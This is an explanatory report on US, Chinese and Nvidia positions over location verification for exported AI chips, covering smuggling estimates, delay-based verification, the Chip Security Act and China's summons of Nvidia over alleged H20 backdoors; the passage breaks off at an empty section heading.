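# US, Chinese and Nvidia positions on location verification for AI chips

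## How an AI chip's location can be checked, and why Washington wanted it

Location verification is any method of checking that an AI chip is in the country, or at the site, where its export terms allow it to be. AI chips are the costly processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, that developers use in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers get round the restrictions, so since 2025 members of Congress have wanted exported chips to include a way to verify their location. China and Nvidia both objected. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. Nvidia denied having any such controls, and later built software that can indicate a chip's location.

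### What the controls forbid

The US rules date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced computing chips. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter needs a BIS licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China, and BIS presumes it will refuse licences for the most capable ones. The obligation still applies after a chip is exported. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a foreign company that resells one is also liable under US law.

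The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both loosened and tightened these rules during 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Officials still presume denial for stronger chips and for chips re-exported from a third country.

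A second rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists five countries for which exporters now need licences because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Diversion is when an exported chip goes to a buyer or country its export terms do not allow, including by smuggling. The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

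### How chips get to China anyway

Most AI chips sold abroad are made outside the United States and never enter it. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes each of those sales as an opening for smugglers. Smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally and ships them on.

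The alleged schemes vary widely in size. In a Florida case recounted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), prosecutors described a fake property company in Tampa that sent 400 Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme that used a sham company in Southeast Asia; he has pleaded not guilty. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, examined Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings and found that purchases by Chinese universities were another route.

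Nobody has a count of all the AI chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. In physical chips, the median is about 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to 1.09 million. At the median, smuggled hardware would supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

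Epoch AI's researchers made two estimates and blended them into the published figure. For the export-side estimate, they added up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted that total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese-side estimate, they multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by an assumed volume per vendor, which gave a median of about 700,000.

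The detection rate is the weak point of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range of 10 to 80 per cent alone changes the export-side total by a factor of eight. The case list is also lopsided, with the Supermicro indictment and press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, making up about nine-tenths of it. Most of the allegations had not been through a court when Epoch AI published in April 2026.

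The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier produced a similar estimate, with a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, against Epoch AI's 169,000 (CNAS 2025). The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI modelled its vendor calculation on the CNAS one. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, but this one is large and in the direction smuggling would produce.

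Washington is interested in location verification because BIS has no dependable way to find a chip once it has left the first buyer. The agency relies on tips, intelligence, licensing data and occasional visits. On 3 December 2026, senators were still asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang could not, or would not, tell them.

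### Timing a reply

Most researchers favour delay-based location verification, which CSET calls "ping-based". It uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to estimate how far away the chip can be.

1. Before any check, the manufacturer gives the chip its own secret cryptographic key and records the public key that matches it. Advanced data-centre chips already contain such keys.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge: a random number it has never sent before.
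3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. This is attestation, the chip's proof of its identity. Because the number is new, the chip cannot have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server notes the time at which the reply arrives and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed it.
5. The elapsed time sets a maximum distance.

The formula is short:

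maximum distance = (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km in all, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China.

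A stricter calculation would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster. Given the same reply, the chip must be within 1,500 km, and the conclusion does not change.

The result is a maximum distance, which does little to show where within that range the chip is. Bends in cables, network congestion and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all delay the reply and widen the circle. Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are within 1,000 km of Singapore, so the check above could not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one moved to Malaysia. A slow reply is also inconclusive. At 30 milliseconds, the circle has a radius of 3,000 km and includes much of southern China, but that doesn't prove the chip is there.

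More landmark servers help, because the chip must lie inside every circle at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to combine the circles and convert delay into distance, and lists how accurate the results can be near the countries that matter as an open question. The servers' recorded positions must also be correct. In a test for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 responding probes returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The register entry was wrong, and the researchers' method discarded it.

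The server receives only the chip's distance and identity, and no information about the data on the chip or the work it is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a variant that could reveal even less, in which the device takes the measurement itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area.

### The alternatives

BIS could also send inspectors, rely on companies' own paperwork or use satellite positioning. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the delay-based proposal in detail and is the source of the precision figures below for satellite and delay-based methods.

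| Method | Cost | Precision | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High; needs trained staff at each site | The individual rack and serial number | High; inspectors enter the data centre |
| Company records and declarations | Staff time; practical only for a sample of chips | An address on paper, as reliable as the paper | Low |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Would probably need an antenna at the site | About 3–100 m in most cases | Gives away the exact site |
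| Delay-based location verification | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | About 10–1,000 km | Low; a coarse distance only |

Satellite positioning is a poor way to check a chip's location because the signals often do not get through data-centre walls, and a motivated owner can falsify them cheaply. Paperwork has a similar weakness, and Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low.

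Inspection is the standard for judging the other methods, but it is fallible. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants staged an inspection. CSET's researchers compared inspections with delay-based checks by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. However, the model's inputs are assumptions, because no one has yet run either method at scale on exported AI chips.

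The researchers disagree about a cheaper physical check, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and tells the owner to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high. CSET's team considers mail-in inspection insufficiently secure and accepts only on-site inspection and delay-based checks.

### Reporting, restricting and disabling

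Much of the argument over these checks runs together three functions that are technically separate.

*Reporting* a location means that somebody learns roughly where a chip is. The chip keeps working whatever the answer.

*Restricting* a chip by location, usually called geofencing or region locking, means that its firmware slows or stops it when it is in the wrong place or cannot be confirmed to be in the right one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes this as a further step that may need more extensive changes to the chip to be secure.

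*Disabling* a chip remotely requires a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner stop the chip wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related mechanism, in which a chip runs only for a licensed amount of computation and then shuts down or slows until the operator gets another licence. Whoever issues the licences can stop the chip by not issuing more.

A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device without its owner's knowledge or consent. A location check that the manufacturer documents and the owner agrees to install does not fit that definition.

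Delay-based location verification needs only the reporting function, and the Chip Security Act, the bill before Congress, requires only that. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying it should not be read to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the researchers who developed the idea also discussed the other functions. Brass and Aarne listed region locking among the actions regulators could take once they had location data. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that reliable location data could be used to find and deactivate chips in export-controlled countries. A foreign buyer who suspects that reporting will lead to these other functions can therefore cite published proposals, though the proposals are not evidence that any chip on sale contains such a function.

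A location check built into the chip is different from a tracker packed beside it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices into shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Those devices follow a crate in transit, when the chips inside have no power or network connection and so cannot answer a landmark server.

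### Feasibility, cost and the chips already sold

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment so far. It concludes that the most robust option would be a central delay-based system that gives investigators leads to follow up with physical inspections. This would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would make smuggling more expensive. The authors also say the method has significant shortcomings, which they think have had too little attention.

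Avellar and Grunewald, writing the same month, are more optimistic. They looked for methods that BIS could have working in about a year and rated this one highly effective. They note that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The table shows their cost figures. The annual figure matches 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, numbers that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. All of these figures come from the 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, and Grunewald works at the same institute, so their repetition adds no independent support. The upper annual figure is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal 2027. Paying investigators to act on the results may cost more than the servers.

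The changes to the chip itself are mostly software. The manufacturer would issue a firmware update that protects the key and lets the chip answer landmark servers, and software to handle the messages. According to Transformer, one IAPS estimate is that this could take as little as six months, while a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

An update might also work on chips that customers already own, whereas a redesign would help only with future sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips would take more than a year to replace most of the existing stock, and warns that retrofitting depends on finding the old ones. Honest owners can install an update, but the people holding the chips BIS most wants to locate have no reason to. Still, if most chips in a shipment respond and some never do, BIS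 would know which buyer to ask about the others.

Even after a successful update, well-resourced owners may try to interfere with the measurement or the chip, so a passed check is strong evidence but not proof. Knowing where a chip is also reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a delay-based check in both cases, and only rules such as the November one on remote access cover the second.

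A measured distance is useful only if it can be compared with a record of where the chip should be, and BIS has no central register of those locations. CSET's proposal would make one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resale. It would also have a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas Avellar and Grunewald would leave the servers to the chip manufacturers.

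## The Chip Security Act and the US government's position

The Chip Security Act would let BIS check where exported AI chips are and keep a register of them. The bill grew out of a more ambitious plan by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before entering Congress. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) reports that Foster's plan would give Commerce six months to write rules for tracking exported chips, and would also have it write rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster said blocking startup would be harder to build, but he wanted to begin discussing both.

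Three days later Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate bill (S. 1705) that required only the tracking. According to Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), Commerce would require location verification within six months, make exporters report diversion or tampering, and study other mechanisms with the Defense Department. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a similar House bill (H.R. 3447) on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) lists eight backers, four from each party, including Foster as a co-lead.

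The study clause in a marked-up July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still contained a remnant of the boot lock. It directed the Commerce Department to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That wording was gone by late August.

### What the bill would require

The latest public wording appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It largely follows the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March.

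The bill covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The 2025 drafts identify these by export control classification numbers, the codes BIS uses for controlled goods. Chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres are exempt, as are chips inside the United States. A company that only manufactures chips to someone else's design has no duties under the bill.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Several things qualify:

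- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based location verification, which the bill calls "ping-based";
- in the 2025 drafts, any other mechanism that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

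The bill calls the declarations "attestations", but companies make them without using a cryptographic key in a chip. Commerce chooses among the mechanisms and may set different ones for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept declarations from an American cloud company in Japan but require timed checks for a reseller in Malaysia. Nvidia might therefore not have to add anything to some of its chips.

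The reporting clause has changed more than the rest. The 2025 versions required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly after obtaining "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The 2026 versions describe a duty to report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This trigger is much wider because it would include a chip that stops responding. Under the June text, however, Commerce's final rule "may" include this duty but does not have to.

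Commerce would also gain the power to verify who owns exported chips and where they are, and to record each chip's location and current user. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. In 2025 the power to demand information reached only licence holders. Keeping the record is optional, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal background, considers a mistake.

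Finally, Commerce must assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three more years. Each assessment must cover cost, the effect on chip performance, any new security weaknesses and what it would cost someone to defeat the mechanisms at scale. Commerce may then require the improvements within two more years. In the May 2025 version, the first assessment was due after one year, and Commerce had to require any improvements it judged appropriate.

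The bill does not require a kill switch. Under its rules of construction, nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The clause does not ban these measures. It limits what the Act itself directs Commerce to do, and the June text does not change Commerce's other enforcement powers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, therefore goes too far when it describes an early draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

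### How the requirement loosened

The changes between versions mostly give Commerce and exporters more flexibility. The August 2025 text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was Huizenga's first attempt to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. It was still a discussion draft, with the drafters' questions in brackets, including one about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

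| Version | Deadline | What a covered chip needs | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | Compulsory |
| Marked-up draft, July 2025 | One year | The same, with audits and company declarations listed as acceptable | Compulsory |
| Defence bill text, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | Compulsory |
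| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that can reliably detect diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Compulsory |
| Defence bill text, June 2026 | One year | The same, so far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations | Optional |

Those recommendations come from a new first step, an assessment of the available mechanisms. Commerce would have 210 days to complete it and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. Commerce, with the State, Defense and Energy departments, could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security interests, and if Commerce's other export control powers had not solved the problem. Congress would get 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification for it.

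Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry produced the longer deadlines. CSIS also made a public case for them, objecting that six months was far too short for a major change to a chip's design. That objection matters less now that the bill requires no physical changes.

Every version of the bill limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, but none defines either word or sets a maximum error, a distance or a minimum frequency for checks. Commerce has a year to impose a requirement, but the technique must be usable on the day the bill becomes law, so an exporter could argue that firmware not yet installed on exported chips fails that test. Commerce would decide whether a technique qualifies, with little supervision from the courts, because the June text carries over the export control law's exemption from most ordinary judicial review.

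Audits and declarations are plainly feasible today, so a cautious Commerce Department could require only those. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. The concern is realistic, since *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill, describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels. A timed check would be much harder to fake, but the bill does not guarantee one.

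### The arguments over the bill

Supporters say that verification would allow freer trade in chips as well as catch smugglers. According to the 2025 drafts, it could permit "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to American partners. Cotton made the same argument when he introduced his bill. Commerce would have to tell Congress about any relaxations of the controls it recommends, but it would not be required to recommend any.

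By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, predicts in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that enactment would increase the number of licences BIS denies. BIS could use the data both to approve trusted buyers faster and to refuse doubtful ones more often. CBO estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes what the mechanisms would cost industry, because CBO does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate on private companies.

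Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a more modest case to Reuters. He said BIS does not know which chips to investigate once they are overseas, and that location data would let it separate chips very unlikely to have been smuggled from those worth a closer look. This argument holds even if the measurements are fairly inaccurate, as long as Commerce requires more than paperwork. FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal before the committee vote, presented the bill as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures, but the text the committee then passed would let Commerce accept audits instead.

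The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and its rival AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

The strongest part of this objection is that location verification is "untested". Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of AI chips across its data centres, which shows that the technology can work. But Google runs those data centres and has no reason to deceive its own system, whereas a smuggler would. The claim that verification is "infeasible" is harder to defend. Foster and independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had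 privately agreed they could do it. The committee's text also accepts audits and company declarations, which are neither new nor infeasible.

CSIS also objects that smugglers could fool location checks with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These methods work against checks that rely on an internet address, but they cannot make a signed reply arrive sooner. Its stronger objections are that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Under the March reporting clause, BIS could receive many reports about chips that were only switched off.

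CSIS also worries about trust and compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption scheme of the 1990s that gave officials access to the keys. Foreign firms responded by marketing their alternatives as more private. The analogy is loose, because Clipper would have exposed the content of communications, while a delay-based check exposes a rough location. But a buyer who distrusts Washington may not care about the difference and may buy elsewhere. CSIS would rather start with voluntary checks and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, review feasibility before any mandate. The 210-day assessment in the June text partly meets the request for a review.

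The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mandate is a danger to the chips it is supposed to protect. The 2025 drafts disclaimed any mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June 2026 text changes this to "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for small added risks.

Like the chip makers, some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's Chinese-language summary of an NBC report, says that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis endorsed the bill in a joint letter to congressional leaders. The companies argued that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals. They acknowledged that they would benefit, because they develop location-tracking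 technology. GeoComply also wrote a paper on the subject with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. The companies have relevant expertise, but they also have a financial reason to predict higher chip sales.

### What the administration has done itself

The executive branch has shown interest in location verification without waiting for Congress, but it has not committed to a mandate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that officials work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (5 August 2025) reported that a senior official had described discussions about possible "software or physical changes". Physical changes would go further than the bill, which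 does not direct Commerce to require any.

The bill's sponsors have emphasized its connection to the plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, says the bill advances the plan "by implementing location verification". The plan asked officials only to explore the idea, and a legal requirement goes considerably further. Huizenga adds that the bill benefited from the administration's technical assistance, but agencies can give such assistance on bills they do not endorse.

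US authorities reportedly hid trackers in some chip shipments, an enforcement tactic that depended on secrecy. The bill would instead set published requirements for whole categories of chips. A foreign customer may reasonably find the hidden trackers more alarming.

BIS has meanwhile acted through its own licensing rules. Its November 2026 rule limits remote access, which affects who can use a chip even when the chip stays where its licence allows. The Chip Security Act largely does not address this kind of use.

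### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*) and sent it to the full House. Neither chamber is known to have held a separate floor vote on it since.

The Chip Security Act's sponsors turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether that version included Huizenga's June amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version by mid-October, and in November the Chip Security Act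 was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the Senate version.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defence bill without such additions, to avoid harming the chip industry, in his 17 November opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026). A few days later, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, after he had resigned amid reports that raised security concerns. The board said his return posed no national security risk. But members of both parties criticised the decision, and several said it made tighter controls on chip exports to China more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*.

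On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export control bills in the defense bill. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

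The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since it was among those under consideration in November. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, which would show whether reports to BIS are compulsory, as in March, or optional, as in June. Both chambers would then have to pass the defence bill and the president sign it. If that does not happen before this Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce the Chip Security Act.

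Foster is planning a stricter bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he intends to introduce it in the new year and that it would require licences to operate advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. This resembles the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. It is not yet clear whether he means a legal permit for the operator or a lock that stops an unlicensed chip from running. Only the lock would bring back the remote control that the current bill disclaims.

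## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. As part of its case, the CAC cited a call by members of Congress for tracking in exported chips. The bill proposing this was less than three months old, whereas Nvidia had been selling the H20 since late 2023.

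### A chip Washington had just released

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023. The chip is a slimmed-down version of the H100, according to the German technology site heise (*"Sophisticated" backdoors*). The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in July, about two weeks before the summons (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Huang announced the reversal while in Beijing. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to Chen's commentary *For Nvidia* (2025).

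The reversal had critics in both countries. Senior Democratic senators wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expressing "grave concerns", and Moolenaar wanted the ban kept. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article, reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could help curb the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the ban to be lifted.

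On 21 July, two days before the US AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, China's Ministry of State Security warned in a WeChat post that some foreign-made chips might contain planted backdoors. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems.

### What the CAC demanded

The CAC required Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold in China and to submit supporting material. It cited three laws without giving article numbers. Geopolitechs identifies the provisions that allow a summons:

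- Under Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials who discover a significant security risk, or an incident, may summon the head of a network operator. The operator must then take the measures they require.
- Article 44 of the Data Security Law gives them a similar power over organisations and individuals whose data processing carries significant risks.
- Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers companies that process personal information. Officials may also make such a company commission an outside audit.

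These provisions apply only loosely to a chip seller, because Nvidia's customers in China run the networks and process the data. The CAC did not explain in its statement how selling them processors made Nvidia responsible under each law.

A summons in Chinese law obliges a company to answer the regulator and make any corrections it orders. It is not usually a penalty, and the matter can end there. Chen gives the example of Walmart, which the Chinese authorities summoned in March 2025 without taking further action. The fines at stake were also trivial for Nvidia, since a company that refused to fix a security defect in its product faced at most 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000).

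The main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Other companies became wary of Micron too. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials had not publicly mentioned a review of the H20. Geopolitechs wrote that one was likely if Washington kept pushing location verification and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator.

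### What the experts had revealed

The CAC relied on the calls from US lawmakers and on a disclosure by American AI experts whom it did not name. English versions of that disclosure differ on an important point.

- The state news agency's own English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), has the experts disclosing that the "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies of Nvidia chips "have matured".
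- heise's translation is close to this: the technology "is mature".
- An unofficial translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) has the chips themselves containing "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies".
- A news report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*) drops the word "mature" and says the chips "have location tracking".

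The first two versions could describe a technology that is ready for use but not necessarily in any Nvidia product. In the last two, it is already in chips on sale. Xinhua's wording is probably the most reliable, since it comes directly from the state news agency and Geopolitechs' translation agrees with it. On that reading, the CAC did not assert that the H20 has either function. But it did say that Nvidia's chips had serious security issues, and a reader would naturally connect those issues with the two functions.

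It is not known who the experts were. The closest public match is from May 2025, when Foster and independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. If the CAC was referring to this, it supports only the tracking half of the claim, because Foster also said that a way to stop chips from starting up would be harder to build.

Neither piece of evidence shows what is in an H20. The Chip Security Act was a bill that had not advanced since its introduction, and it concerned requirements that Commerce might place on later exports. If anything, a campaign to add tracking suggests that US officials did not already have it.

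The feasibility of location tracking is also weak evidence that the H20 already has it. A chip that contains the key for a delay-based check does not report its location without firmware and servers that use the key. When Nvidia privately assured Foster that tracking was feasible, it was describing something it could add.

Commenters on Schneier's post also pointed out that a Chinese data centre could stop a shutdown command from reaching the chip by blocking outside connections. A kill switch would then work only if Nvidia had designed the chip to stop whenever it lost contact. In that case, H20s in isolated data centres would have been failing since 2023, and their owners would have had good reason to complain. One commenter quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor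 and pointed to the lack of detail in the CAC's announcement.

### Why Nvidia could not easily clear itself

All this makes a working kill switch in the H20 unlikely, but it does not rule out a dormant one, and Nvidia's denial could not either. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* (2025), which summarises a Taiwanese news agency's report, quotes two Chinese commentators on this problem. Guo Tao, an AI expert, said that outsiders cannot inspect a closed chip design and that a company's promises will not satisfy a national security review. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that Nvidia had denied the risks without offering technical evidence. They suggested third-party audits, code reviews or an endorsement from an international authority.

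An audit would help, within limits. Auditors could read the firmware and watch what a chip sends over a network, but the next update might change the firmware, and a hidden function might respond only to a signal that no tester thinks to send. The hardware is even harder to check because a data-centre chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a laboratory that grinds a sample down layer by layer destroys it and learns little about the chips it did not examine. Nvidia would also have to show its designs to experts acceptable to the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to replace Nvidia.

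The CAC's task was much easier, because a single H20 that responded to an unexplained message or shut down on a remote command would have proved its point. By early December 2026, the CAC did not appear to have published such a demonstration or any other findings from the summons.

### From commentary to import limits

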